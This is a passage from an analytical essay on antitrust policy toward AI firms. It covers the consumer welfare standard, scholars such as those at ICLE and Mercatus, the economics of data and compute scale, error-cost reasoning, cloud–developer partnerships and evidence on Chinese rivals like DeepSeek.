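# Law-and-economics scholars on the consumer welfare standard, AI scale and China

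## The consumer welfare standard and the scholars who defend it

Antitrust law limits how firms may agree with one another, merge, or use market power against their rivals. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department enforce most of it. Some scholars and former officials think both agencies should hold back from acting against the large artificial intelligence companies, while others disagree. The argument for holding back may rest on efficiency, since big firms can serve buyers cheaply and well, or on China, since weakening American firms could let a rival state take the lead.

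Most of these scholars start from the consumer welfare standard, the test that American courts have used for almost half a century.

### The test and its limits

Under the standard, a judge who sees firms restraining competition asks whether the restraint harms competition in ways that hurt buyers, through price, output, quality or innovation. Erik Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, sets out the measure behind the test. A buyer's gain from a purchase is what the good is worth to that buyer, less what the buyer pays:

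consumer surplus = valuation − price

Consumer welfare is the sum of consumers' surpluses across a market, counting zero for people who do not buy. Suppose a subscriber values an AI service at $30 a month and pays $20, for a surplus of $10. If a merger raises the price to $24 and changes nothing else, the surplus drops to $6, and subscribers who valued the service at $22 cancel. But if the merger also improves the service, so that the first subscriber now values it at $36, their surplus rises to $12 despite the higher price. Judges rarely calculate this sum, and usually look at price or output instead, using economic theory to work out when those measures are misleading.

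Price fixing and bid rigging among rivals are illegal without any case-by-case inquiry. Courts judge most other conduct under the rule of reason, weighing harm against benefit in each case. Satya Marar's *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* (2024), a primer from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, summarizes the main rules. A firm may win a monopoly with a better product but may not protect it by blocking challengers, which is why Microsoft lost its case over PC operating systems in 2001. Deep price cuts are legal unless a firm sells below cost to destroy a rival and has a reasonable prospect of recouping the loss later. Mergers are unlawful if they may substantially lessen competition.

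The word "consumer" is slightly misleading. Hovenkamp points out that when the defendant is a buyer, courts look at the harm to its suppliers or workers. For example, AI laboratories that agreed to hold down engineers' pay could not defend themselves by showing that subscriptions had become cheaper.

The consumer welfare standard does not count harm outside competition, though. Hovenkamp imagines an eccentric billionaire who uses a fortune to interfere in politics. Breaking up the billionaire's companies might do society some good, but that benefit does not count under the standard. When a court measures market power, it can count a Chinese developer that sells a cheap model to American customers as a commercial competitor like any other. Whether that developer's success would strengthen a hostile state is a strategic question, which also falls outside the standard, whichever side the answer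 would favour.

The consumer welfare standard does not by itself justify cautious enforcement. The case for caution also depends on the error-cost argument, which holds that wrongly stopping good conduct does more lasting damage than wrongly allowing bad conduct. Hovenkamp accepts the standard but rejects that argument, and wants more enforcement against platforms that shut out rivals. Critics such as Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, have treated the two as a single position, but it is possible to accept the standard without the error-cost argument, as Hovenkamp does.

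### From Chicago to the Supreme Court

Before the standard took hold, judges could stop a merger for reasons that had little to do with consumers. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court wrote that the law protects competition, not competitors, a line that defenders of the standard still repeat. But the justices also cited Congress's wish to promote "the protection of viable, small, locally owned business" and accepted that this would occasionally mean higher costs. The libertarian Cato Institute (2025) still calls the decision "infamous". Courts of the period also banned outright some practices that, according to Cato, economists showed could often make people better off.

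The reaction began at the University of Chicago and spread. Douglas Ginsburg, in *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, a 2022 speech, credits the economists Aaron Director and Harold Demsetz and the law professors Richard Posner, Robert Bork, William Baxter and Phillip Areeda. Areeda taught at Harvard, so "Chicago school" is a loose label. The phrase "consumer welfare" came from Bork, who described the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, as a "consumer welfare prescription" in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). The Supreme Court quoted those words with approval the next year in *Reiter v. Sonotone*. Bork used "consumer welfare" to mean the efficiency of the whole economy, counting producers' gains as well as buyers', so a merger that raised prices could still pass if it saved enough in costs.

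Over the following decades the Court overruled about half a dozen of its precedents. It had already lifted the automatic ban on exclusive sales territories in 1977. It did the same for maximum resale prices in 1997 and minimum resale prices in 2007, and in each case left judges to weigh the effects. The agencies also changed their policies. Baxter, who took over the Antitrust Division in 1981, dropped its "Nine No-Nos", a list of patent-licensing practices that the division had presumed to be anticompetitive.

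Ginsburg calls all this a victory for economic rationality and the rule of law, but the claim about the rule of law is debatable. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids restraints of trade and monopolization, and it does not contain the phrase "consumer welfare". Marar defends the standard but describes the Act as a response to fears that the trusts could threaten American democracy as well as harm ordinary citizens. John Newman's *Lawless Antitrust* (2026) attacks the modern case law on similar grounds. The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), an interview about the paper, summarizes its subject as the divergence of doctrine from the statutory text. This objection has force against Bork's claim about what Congress intended, but less against the standard as a working rule, because the Supreme Court has long treated the Sherman Act as a statute whose meaning judges develop as economic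 conditions change.

### One investment, two readings

The neo-Brandeisians take their name from Louis Brandeis, an early twentieth-century Supreme Court justice. They are concerned about concentrated economic power itself, as well as its effects on price and output. In a 2017 article that Ginsburg quotes, Khan and Sandeep Vaheesan argued that antitrust should protect small suppliers as well as consumers, keep markets open, and "disperse economic and political power".

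A company that rents out computing power might buy a large minority stake in a developer of foundation models, which are large AI models that others can adapt to many uses. The developer would agree to train its models on the investor's servers. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's with Anthropic roughly fit this description.

An enforcer applying the consumer welfare standard first defines the market by deciding which clouds and which models compete closely with one another. The enforcer then tests for foreclosure, asking whether the investor could deny computing power to rival developers or deny the model to rival clouds, and whether doing so would be profitable. Marar stresses that courts look at a firm's incentive to do harm as well as its ability. If other developers can rent servers elsewhere, and customers can still get the model through other clouds, the enforcer has no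 case. The investment may even help buyers, because it gives a young developer the money and machines to challenge bigger ones. But if the developer must sell only through the investor's cloud, and customers have no comparable model to turn to, harm is plausible and an enforcer faithful to the standard should pursue it.

Neo-Brandeisians would object to that second deal too, but the two schools disagree about the first. In the neo-Brandeisian view, a company that already dominates one layer of the industry has gained influence over a firm that depends on it, and this is a reason to act before any price changes. Khan has proposed barring dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that rely on them. Applied to cloud computing, such a rule could forbid the stake regardless of what the contract allowed. The rule is attractive because everyone can understand it in advance. Zephyr Teachout,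 whom Hovenkamp cites as a leading voice of the movement, wants "administrable, publicly legible rules" and only a limited role for economic analysis of each case.

Defenders of the standard answer that such a rule would have deprived the developer of its capital, and that size is a poor guide to political influence. Ginsburg observes that car dealers regularly beat car manufacturers in the legislatures. Hovenkamp adds that small firms can pool their lobbying through trade associations, which the Constitution protects, so breaking up a large firm would not necessarily reduce its industry's political influence. This seems to me a strong reply to the general theory about political power, but it has little bearing on a handful of firms whose product much of the economy may come to need.

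The standard's defenders have weaker arguments about timing, because a test based on effects works worst when those effects are years away, as they often are in AI.

The neo-Brandeisian view has influenced the antitrust agencies. Under President Biden, they issued merger guidelines that rely more heavily on market share, and they have kept those guidelines under President Trump.

### The people

The most organised group is the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit that Geoffrey Manne founded in 2009 and leads as president. Manne previously taught law, worked in Microsoft's legal department and worked briefly at the FTC. Dirk Auer directs ICLE's work on competition policy and Kristian Stout its work on innovation policy. Lazar Radic is a senior scholar there and teaches law at IE University in Madrid. ICLE's directory, *Affiliates around the World*, also lists academics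 whose main posts are elsewhere, including Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and Judge Ginsburg. Ginsburg also sits on ICLE's board of academic advisers, so he is a participant in the debate over the standard as well as a historian of it.

Several of the former FTC officials have similar ties. Daniel Gilman spent more than 16 years as an attorney adviser at the commission before joining ICLE. Ginger Zhe Jin, an ICLE affiliate, once directed the FTC's Bureau of Economics and has worked as an economist at Amazon. Alden Abbott, the commission's general counsel from 2018 to 2021, is now at Mercatus. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) urged the agencies to promise that they will ordinarily leave alone joint AI research, shared data-centre projects and common safety testing,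 as long as the partners do not use them to fix prices or shut out rivals. Melissa Holyoak, a former Republican commissioner, also belongs to this group.

The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, is more loosely connected to the group. F. Scott Kieff, a law professor at George Washington University and an ICLE affiliate, was a senior fellow there and worked on property rights and the commercialisation of inventions.

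These scholars share a method and a set of founding texts, but they can disagree about any given case. An affiliation doesn't prove that someone holds a particular position. ICLE's directory, for example, includes a specialist in firearms law, a historian of economic thought and an adjunct professor at Peking University. Party is also a weak guide to their views. The centre-left Progressive Policy Institute's *Charting a Center Left Course For Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) rejects the anti-monopoly movement in terms that Ginsburg could endorse, while Roger Alford, a former Justice Department official under Trump, describes himself as a conservative populist in *Corruption Takes Center Stage* (2026).

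Some think tanks reach the same conclusions for different reasons. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argues from national competitiveness, focusing on whether American industry keeps its lead. In November 2026 an ITIF speaker joined a panel on how national security should figure in antitrust decisions, a question the consumer welfare standard does not address. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, distrusts regulation in general, including antitrust law itself.

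The arguments are easier to separate than the people who make them. In ITIF's *Antitrust Undone*, Barnett defends the consumer welfare standard on ordinary economic grounds and also warns that European-style enforcement would damage American competitiveness. A reader has to examine such a text closely to see which argument supports its conclusions.

### The funding question

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) disclose in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that ICLE receives financial support from "numerous companies, foundations, and individuals", including firms with interests on both sides of the positions it takes. They say this support is unrestricted unless otherwise noted, but they don't name the donors or give amounts.

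The Global Antitrust Institute, part of George Mason University's law school, offers free economics training to policymakers. It lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, Qualcomm and ICLE among its general donors between the 2018–19 and 2022–23 fiscal years. The institute says that it accepts no support that would limit its freedom to pursue its mission, and that nobody outside its faculty and staff reviews or approves its teaching materials.

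Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown, whose research features in ProMarket's *Antitrust and Competition*, use the term "ideological capture" for influence over regulators that does not depend on lobbying. Applied to this field, the term describes critics' worry that companies can pay for the teaching and research from which judges and officials learn what counts as sound economics. Companies could do this without dictating what anyone writes, by funding people who already agree with them.

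If donors choose scholars for views they already hold, the funding explains how much attention an argument gets but doesn't show whether it is right. For example, who paid for a paper has no bearing on whether rival developers can rent computing power elsewhere. Funding is still a good reason to check such claims against outside evidence and to look for cases that weaken the argument, which a sponsored author might have left out.

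## The economic theory of scale and restraint

The economic case for caution rests on two claims about scale. The first is that owning a great deal of data gives an AI company little protection from rivals, so a lead in AI should not last. The second is that large amounts of computing power and capital are beneficial because they let big firms fund and host developers that would otherwise struggle to compete. ICLE made both claims in July 2024, in comments to the Justice Department on competition in AI.

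It isn't obvious that the two fit together. If size brings large savings, a small rival should find it hard to survive.

### Data and diminishing returns

Many enforcers worry about data-network effects, in which more users generate more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. ICLE replies that past a certain point extra data barely improves the product, so a developer with enough data can compete with one that has far more.

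Diminishing returns to data shrink a leader's advantage, but whether the remaining gap matters depends on the product. Suppose that a model's error rate halves each time its training examples quadruple, from 8% with one million examples to 4% with four million and 2% with 16 million. A rival that always has a quarter of the leader's data is four percentage points behind when the leader has four million examples and two points behind when the leader has 16 million. Buyers may not notice a two-point gap in a holiday planner, but they would in software that reads X-rays.

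ICLE relies mostly on reviews of earlier studies. Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data even where one would expect them. Manne and Auer concluded that claims of "extreme" returns to scale in technology are "greatly overblown". ICLE also points to companies that won without a data advantage. Google overtook Yahoo with far fewer users, and Uber and Lyft had no customer data when they took on the taxi companies. These cases show that a company with a better product can beat one with more data, but not how often that happens, because the challengers that failed are mostly forgotten.

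The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* adds that having the right data can matter more than having a lot of it. A face-recognition tool for a large American city will work better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one race or sex. It also points out that people join a social network because other people are on it, but don't choose a chatbot for that reason.

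ICLE also objects on conceptual grounds that if data that improves a product counts as a barrier to entry, then so does any other improvement, and competing hard becomes an offence. This is right about liability, but a court may also need to know how long a firm's market power will last, and an advantage earned fairly can last as long as one gained by cheating.

Some of the opposition to ICLE's view came from Chicago itself. In 2019, a committee convened by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center listed increasing returns to data among the features that push digital markets towards a single firm. Search is the standard example. Every large search engine receives common queries often enough to answer them well, but an engine with ten times the traffic receives many more rare ones and can use people's clicks to improve its results. Returns to data can diminish for each query while the bigger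 engine stays ahead overall, because there are always more rare queries to learn from.

ICLE had included the Justice Department's search case against Google among actions it thought had little or no empirical support. That claim was too strong, at least for search. In August 2024, weeks after ICLE's filing, Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google, finding among other things that its default-placement contracts had denied rivals the queries they needed to compete.

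Chatbots may be different. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek (2023) expected the market to become concentrated but judged data-network effects to be relatively minor so far. These effects could grow as developers use up public text and train more on feedback from users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a model in which a strong enough data loop tips the industry towards monopoly even if no firm breaks the law. The result depends on the strength of the loop, which the two sides dispute.

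### When sharing data helps

ICLE describes a theoretical paper by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright as perhaps the most comprehensive treatment of learning from data. Hagiu and Wright distinguish two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone, as when the writing assistant Grammarly learns from people's corrections. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product for that customer, as when an assistant remembers someone's projects. Across-user learning helps a leading firm win new customers, while within-user learning mainly helps it keep existing ones.

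Some policymakers want to make leading firms share their data with rivals. In a model of this sort, sharing narrows the gap in quality, which helps buyers when the leader is so far ahead that rivals barely constrain its prices. But it also makes each customer less valuable to win. Suppose two evenly matched firms each expect a new subscriber's data to bring in $3 of future profit. Each would be willing to cut its price by up to $3 to win that subscriber. If the firms must share the data, they lose much of the reason for the discount, and buyers may pay more.

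ICLE uses this possibility to argue against compulsory sharing. The argument is good against a blanket rule, especially in a close contest, but much weaker where one firm is far ahead.

Letting customers take what they have learned to another supplier may be a better remedy. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse a business that adapts a developer's model for its own users, at a cost that falls with practice. The lower cost gives the business a reason to stay with the same developer, but the developer finds it harder to keep that business if the experience can be reused with a rival model.

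### Computing power and average cost

ICLE's argument about computing power and capital begins with what large technology firms can offer a start-up. They have money, can usually invest quickly, and can absorb a loss that would ruin a smaller investor. They also own data centres that the start-up can use straight away. Taking a stake in the start-up may also solve a problem that economists call hold-up. A developer that designs its software around one cloud company's chips is vulnerable if that company later raises its prices, but the company has less reason to do so if it owns part of the developer.

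Economies of scale occur when average cost falls as output grows. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the FTC, told the Justice Department in *Comments of the Abundance Institute* that trained models have significant returns to scale because a developer can serve one more user at little extra cost. He sees more limited returns for chips and data centres, since each additional unit has to be manufactured.

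An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and that serving it costs $2 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Buyers want 500 million of these million-token units. If identical firms split the market equally, then:

average cost = (number of firms × training cost) ÷ total units + serving cost

The average cost is $4 with one firm and $6 with two, because the industry has paid $1 billion to train a second model that does the same job. Vipra and Korinek also say in a footnote that a single producer would be efficient in an ideal world, but that in practice it would have substantial market power.

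How much buyers gain depends on the monopolist's price. If it charges $5, it earns $500 million in profit, and buyers still pay $500 million less than they would pay two firms that price at cost. If it charges $8, buyers pay $1 billion more than they would pay the two firms. Under Bork's version of consumer welfare, the monopolist could still be preferable at $8, because profits count and one firm produces the same output at a cost $1 billion lower. Under a test that counts only the effect on buyers, the two firms would be preferable at any monopoly price above $6.

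But two firms might not be able to charge $6. Once both have trained their models, each can serve another unit at a cost of $2, and a price war could leave neither able to recover its $1 billion. Investors who expect this may not fund the second firm. Vipra and Korinek think the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several can.

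The example also leaves out quality. Suppose competition pushes each firm to build a model worth $3 more per unit to buyers than a lone firm's would be. Buyers would then be better off paying $6 a unit with two firms than $4 with one. So a saving in production costs can't by itself justify a monopoly, even under the consumer welfare standard.

### Can both claims be true?

Economies of scale can be too weak to keep rivals out and still count as an efficiency, but only under certain conditions. If buyers in the example wanted five billion units, average cost would be $2.20 with one firm and $2.40 with two. A second firm could easily survive that 20-cent difference, but a 20-cent saving is also a weak justification for a merger. When the same training cost creates both the saving and the handicap for rivals, nobody can treat one as large and the other as small.

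ICLE argues more convincingly that data and computing power are different inputs, and that developers can rent computing power. A start-up that rents servers gets some of the benefit of a large cloud company's low costs without building its own cloud. On this view, scale in cloud computing helps developers and need not shut them out. But the argument depends on the cloud company offering rivals reasonable terms, which it may not want to do if it also sells its own model or owns part of a developer.

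Renting doesn't spread the cost of training, though. A start-up that spends $1 billion on rented servers still has to recover the money from its own customers. The two claims are therefore fairly consistent for cloud computing, but less so for the models.

Investors could cover that cost. The Mercatus Center argues that large capital requirements are not a barrier to entry where capital markets work efficiently and uncertainty is not high. But ICLE's case for restraint stresses the uncertainty of young AI markets, so it is hard to rely on both arguments. The Mercatus Center itself claims both that fixed costs don't keep AI developers out and that, in a market with only a few firms, their scale efficiencies may make up for the output lost to limited competition.

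Vipra and Korinek divide the question more convincingly. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier, where developers can start from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. At the frontier they expected very few leaders. They thought 2023 costs would not deter entry there for long, but that larger and more capable models would bring a serious barrier. They cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and a projection that the cost of computing for a single model would exceed US GDP by 2036 if trends continued.

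That projection now looks like a poor guide. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, reported that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. This is one company's account of its own models, and because the figure covers only most of them, the largest may have used more.

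Kaplan's findings fit ICLE's view that engineering can matter more than sheer volume. But Kaplan studied computing power and didn't test whether user data protects a leader. Kaplan also thinks computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that went on serving customers, so it isn't all a fixed cost.

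On balance, this evidence supports the claim that economies of scale in computing are real, but it suggests that much of the scale lies in the research behind the final training run rather than in the run itself. Vipra and Korinek had warned that cost estimates usually leave out trial runs. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the cost of training in the example to $250 million. Average cost falls to $2.50 with one firm and $3 with two, which makes entry much easier. But if each firm also has to spend $1 billion on research to find the algorithm, average cost rises to $4.50 with one firm and $7 with two. Ease of entry therefore depends heavily on whether discoveries spread between firms, and Vipra and Korinek were already describing growing secrecy among the leading developers in 2023.

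### The error-cost rule

Even if economists agreed about scale, an agency would often have to act before it knew whether a deal was harmful. The error-cost framework tells it to compare the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the conduct is harmful, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking good conduct, and *H* the cost of wrongly allowing bad conduct. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and allowing has an expected cost of *pH*. The agency should therefore intervene when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when:

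*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is 50 and *H* is 100, the threshold is a one-third chance of harm. At a 40% chance, the expected loss is 30 from blocking and 40 from allowing, so the agency should block. At 25%, the expected loss is 37.5 from blocking and 25 from allowing, so it should not block.

The formula is neutral between strict and lenient enforcement, so the case for restraint depends on the numbers people put into it. Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago scholar and later a judge, made the classic case in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984). He argued that a mistaken ruling against a useful practice becomes a precedent and can deprive the whole economy of that practice for years, while a monopolist's high prices attract new competitors who eventually erode its monopoly.

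These scholars think *B* is especially high in young markets. ICLE warns that an agency that stops a large technology firm from investing in a start-up may remove the market leader's most serious challenger. Chilson, drawing on the economist David Teece, argues that standard analysis gives too much weight to prices in existing markets and leaves out products that don't exist yet. If *B* rises from 50 to 300 and *H* stays at 100, the agency needs to be more than 75% sure of harm. Rivalry with China might raise *B* further, but ordinary antitrust analysis can't measure by how much.

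Barnett argues, and ICLE agrees, that uncertainty about business practices is greatest when a market is new, so early intervention carries a high risk of wrongly stopping good ones. But uncertainty also makes an agency more likely to wrongly allow bad ones. Under the original numbers, an official who had no idea whether a deal was harmful, and put the chance at 50%, would have to block it. To justify restraint, Barnett needs evidence that such deals are usually harmless or that blocking them is unusually costly. ICLE does offer reasons to believe both, and the argument depends on them.

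The main reply is that *H* may be high too. Suppose a dominant firm does 20 units of harm a year. If competitors displace it after five years, *H* is 100. If it lasts for 20 years, *H* is 400 before discounting, and the threshold falls from one third to about 11%.

The theory of scale supports restraint in two ways. The claim about data implies that dominance will be brief, which keeps *H* low. The claim about computing power and capital implies that blocking a large firm would waste something valuable, which raises *B*. But if computing scale is that valuable, a firm that controls it may also be very hard to displace. The case for restraint then depends on whether other developers can get that scale elsewhere.

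An agency may also have options between blocking a deal and leaving it alone. It could let a cloud company invest in a developer but forbid an exclusive sales contract, which would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger. Such a remedy reduces the harm from a mistake in either direction, but the simple version of the formula does not include it.

### If antitrust itself stops working

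These arguments assume that competition can survive if agencies make sensible decisions. Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts this in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024). He argues that antitrust depends on four assumptions: that competitive markets give the best information about what people want and who can supply it cheaply, that competition gives firms the right incentives, that giant firms are not inevitable, and that the law can catch anticompetitive conduct. He expects AI, together with technologies such as robotics, to erode all four.

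On scale, Crane takes almost the opposite view from ICLE. He accepts that in simple tasks, such as telling dogs from cats, more learning eventually stops giving any system an advantage because several can become nearly perfect. But he thinks most commercially important tasks are too complex and changeable for this to happen soon. He also expects large economies of scope, meaning savings from using one system for many kinds of work. An AI built to write insurance might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, and later cars.

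Breaking up such a firm would sacrifice large benefits of scale. Crane argues that the government could break up Standard Oil and AT&T with tolerable losses because, in their industries, the benefits of size stopped growing fairly early as firms expanded. If AI's benefits keep growing with scale, voters may not accept worse medicines and higher prices for the sake of having more companies.

The average-cost example shows how the law could fail to restrain low pricing. Courts usually compare a suspiciously low price with some measure of variable cost, which here is the $2 cost of serving another unit. A monopolist that had already paid for training could charge $3 and stay above that cost, while a newcomer with half the market would need to charge $6 to break even. Crane argues that the more of an industry's costs are fixed, the less often prices will be found illegal under this test.

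If Crane is right, restraint looks worse because markets won't correct themselves, but ordinary enforcement won't achieve much either. He expects some form of regulation to replace that enforcement, probably aimed at the objectives that companies program into their AI systems. He assumes that regulators will be able to read those objectives easily, which is doubtful for today's language models. Developers shape much of these models' behaviour through training and can't write down a complete set of goals for regulators to inspect.

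Crane's prediction about market structure is also uncertain. He admits that returns to scale may flatten, which would leave room for several competing systems. His main example of a lasting lead is Google's over Bing in search, where the evidence for a data loop is much stronger than it is for chatbots.

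## Evidence from AI markets, including Chinese rivals

The case for restraint depends on whether young AI developers can get money and computing power and still compete with the firms that supply them. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that they can. He considers it efficient for large technology firms to provide capital and servers while developers provide the ideas. He thinks that if agencies obstructed these deals, only the large firms could afford to build foundation models.

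Barnett accepts that links between firms at different levels of an industry can do harm. In the 1990s Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and tied up the main distribution channels, which made it hard for its rival Netscape to reach users. But he wants evidence that a deal shuts out rivals at least as efficient as the investor, and he finds little in AI.

### Counting the deals

Barnett used Crunchbase, a commercial database, to track 13 large technology firms from July 2019 to December 2025. By his count, they invested in 648 AI companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, backed 136, Samsung 120 and Salesforce 103, while Apple backed none but bought 13. Most of the investments went to applications and software tools, where there are many competitors. Only two of Alphabet's 136 companies built foundation models.

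The total overstates the number of companies because it counts each company once per investor. AI21, a model developer, appears five times. Microsoft's figure is also uncertain, since Barnett gives about 96 companies in his text and 25 in his table. Neither problem changes the general picture of firms investing widely.

A count of companies also doesn't show how important each one is or how much money it received. One of Alphabet's two model developers is Anthropic, which matters far more to competition than a typical app maker. Barnett separately lists 26 funding rounds of at least $100 million that Microsoft joined. These rounds add up to about $32.7 billion from all investors, of which $21.6 billion, roughly two-thirds, went to OpenAI. Barnett describes Microsoft's portfolio as a hedge against uncertainty, but it includes a very large bet on OpenAI.

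He has better evidence in the history of Microsoft's bet on OpenAI. At first, OpenAI could use only Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, which gave it the first chance to supply any new computing power, and in October it gave that up too. OpenAI has also bought computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, licensed its chatbot to Apple, and undercut Microsoft's prices for business customers. Microsoft has no vote on OpenAI's board.

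All this makes it hard to argue that Microsoft controls OpenAI today. It doesn't show that the original exclusivity was harmless, or why it ended. The FTC and several European authorities were examining the partnership while the two companies renegotiated. OpenAI's growing bargaining power may explain the looser terms, but pressure from regulators may also have contributed.

Barnett's appendix lists 17 actions by competition authorities in AI, several of which ended without a case, some for technical reasons. British officials closed their review of Alphabet's investment in Anthropic because it didn't qualify as a reportable merger, and Germany's authority dropped its inquiry into Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's team because the deal fell below a turnover threshold. Neither decision settled whether the deal was good for competition.

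Barnett also asks critics how else OpenAI could have raised so much money so quickly. The question is reasonable, because venture capitalists might well have refused to provide it. But he argues elsewhere that the large sums invested in model developers suggest that capital is not a barrier to entry. Both claims can be true only if the supply of capital includes the tech giants' own money, and in that case a newcomer may need funding from firms it hopes to challenge in order to enter the market.

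### What FTC staff found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, which let its staff see terms that Barnett could not. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's investments of $13.75 billion in OpenAI and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion).

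The contracts gave the cloud companies equity, a share of revenue, and varying degrees of control and exclusivity. Developers received discounted computing power but had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers, the developer gets the machines it needs, as Barnett would expect, but can spend only $1 billion of the investment elsewhere.

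The cloud companies also received confidential technical and financial information from their partners while building their own models. They compete with the partners they supply, which complicates the idea of a division of labour.

In a section on "areas to watch", staff warned that the deals could make cloud companies less willing to sell computing power to other developers and make it harder for their partners to switch clouds. They did not claim that either had happened. They cautioned that the study was not a full economic analysis and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law.

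Two Republican commissioners declined to endorse that section. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, dissented from it but supported publishing the factual findings, which she thought gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than anyone had before. She also joined Ferguson's (2025) separate statement, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which opens with AI's promise for growth and productivity. The disputed section is openly speculative, and a list of possible harms would not be enough to bring a case. But the findings both commissioners were willing to publish include the exclusivity and spending terms that make those harms possible.

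### The case for acting early

Some critics think agencies shouldn't wait for proof. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Corrigan (2025) argues that the market is starting to solidify around firms that control computing power, data, models and the channels through which products reach users. He recommends targeted measures now, including steps to increase competition among suppliers of computing power.

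Corrigan's argument is mainly about innovation. Large firms spend more on research, he writes, but they tend to improve existing products and may suppress inventions that threaten their business. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the answering machine, and the company kept it off the market. In 1956 a settlement with the government forced AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free, and economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Corrigan acknowledges that too much competition can also discourage research, by cutting profits and making it easier for rivals to copy.

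The AT&T case is good evidence for opening up an established monopoly but a poorer guide to a young market, because AT&T had dominated telephones for decades before the settlement.

In a closer parallel, Google engineers had built an AI chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, but managers held it back, according to Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason* (2025). One theory is that the managers feared it would hurt Google's search business.

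### ChatGPT's lead and Google's recovery

That episode complicates ICLE's argument, in its 2024 comments to the Justice Department, that ChatGPT's lead over Google was a sign that companies rich in data could not simply dominate AI. If Google fell behind partly because it chose not to release a product, its slow start is weak evidence of how much its data was worth.

Google has since recovered, and by late 2026 its models were among the strongest available. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a 2026 white paper from ICLE, reports that ChatGPT's share of the world's chatbot traffic fell from about 86% in the year to March 2025 to about 65% in January 2026, as Google's Gemini grew.

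ChatGPT's early lead therefore doesn't show that a data-rich incumbent can't catch up. Google's recovery doesn't prove that data was decisive either, because Google also has its own chips, a large cloud business and widely used products. Meta also has plenty of user data and put its assistant inside WhatsApp, yet ICLE reports that Meta AI's share was still below 1% in January 2026.

ICLE also correctly expected incumbents to become important challengers. It now treats the shift towards Gemini as evidence of healthy rivalry, which is fair while Google is taking business from a much larger leader. ICLE's data claim would look much weaker if Google moved ahead and stayed there for years while start-ups struggled to raise money.

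### Prices and the frontier

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, has broader evidence of competition. Its economists track the best performance a buyer can get at each price, which they call the AI Economic Frontier. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and these developers include American and Chinese firms. A developer typically stays on the frontier for only a few months.

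A cheap, modest model can be on the frontier if nothing better is available at its price. The count of eight developers therefore shows that buyers have more good options across the price range, but it doesn't measure how many firms compete to make the most capable models.

The quality-adjusted price of using language models also fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Buyers' bills may not have fallen as much, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. The task may also be much more useful, so a higher bill isn't necessarily a sign of market power.

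Overall, the OECD's figures fit ICLE's description of model markets better than the prediction that one or two firms would quickly take over. They don't show how much of the improvement came from Chinese competition, or whether current prices cover developers' costs.

### DeepSeek and the argument over monopoly

Chinese competition became hard to ignore in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American reasoning models. Early reports suggested a budget of a few million dollars. Barnett cites later estimates of about $500 million, including development and infrastructure, which is still much less than the leading American firms were spending.

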